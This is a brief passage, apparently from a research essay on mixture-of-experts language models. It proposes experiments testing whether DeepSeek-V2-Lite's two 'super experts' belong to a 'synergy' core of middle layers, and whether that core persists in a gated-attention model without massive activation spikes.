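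No one appears to have tested the overlap. DeepSeek-V2-Lite would be the easiest model to start with, because Su and colleagues have already identified its two super experts. Their positions in the synergy ranking would show whether they belong to the core. A second experiment could repeat the whole ranking in a model with gated attention, which has little need for the spike. If the same middle layers still stood out, the core would not depend on massive activations.
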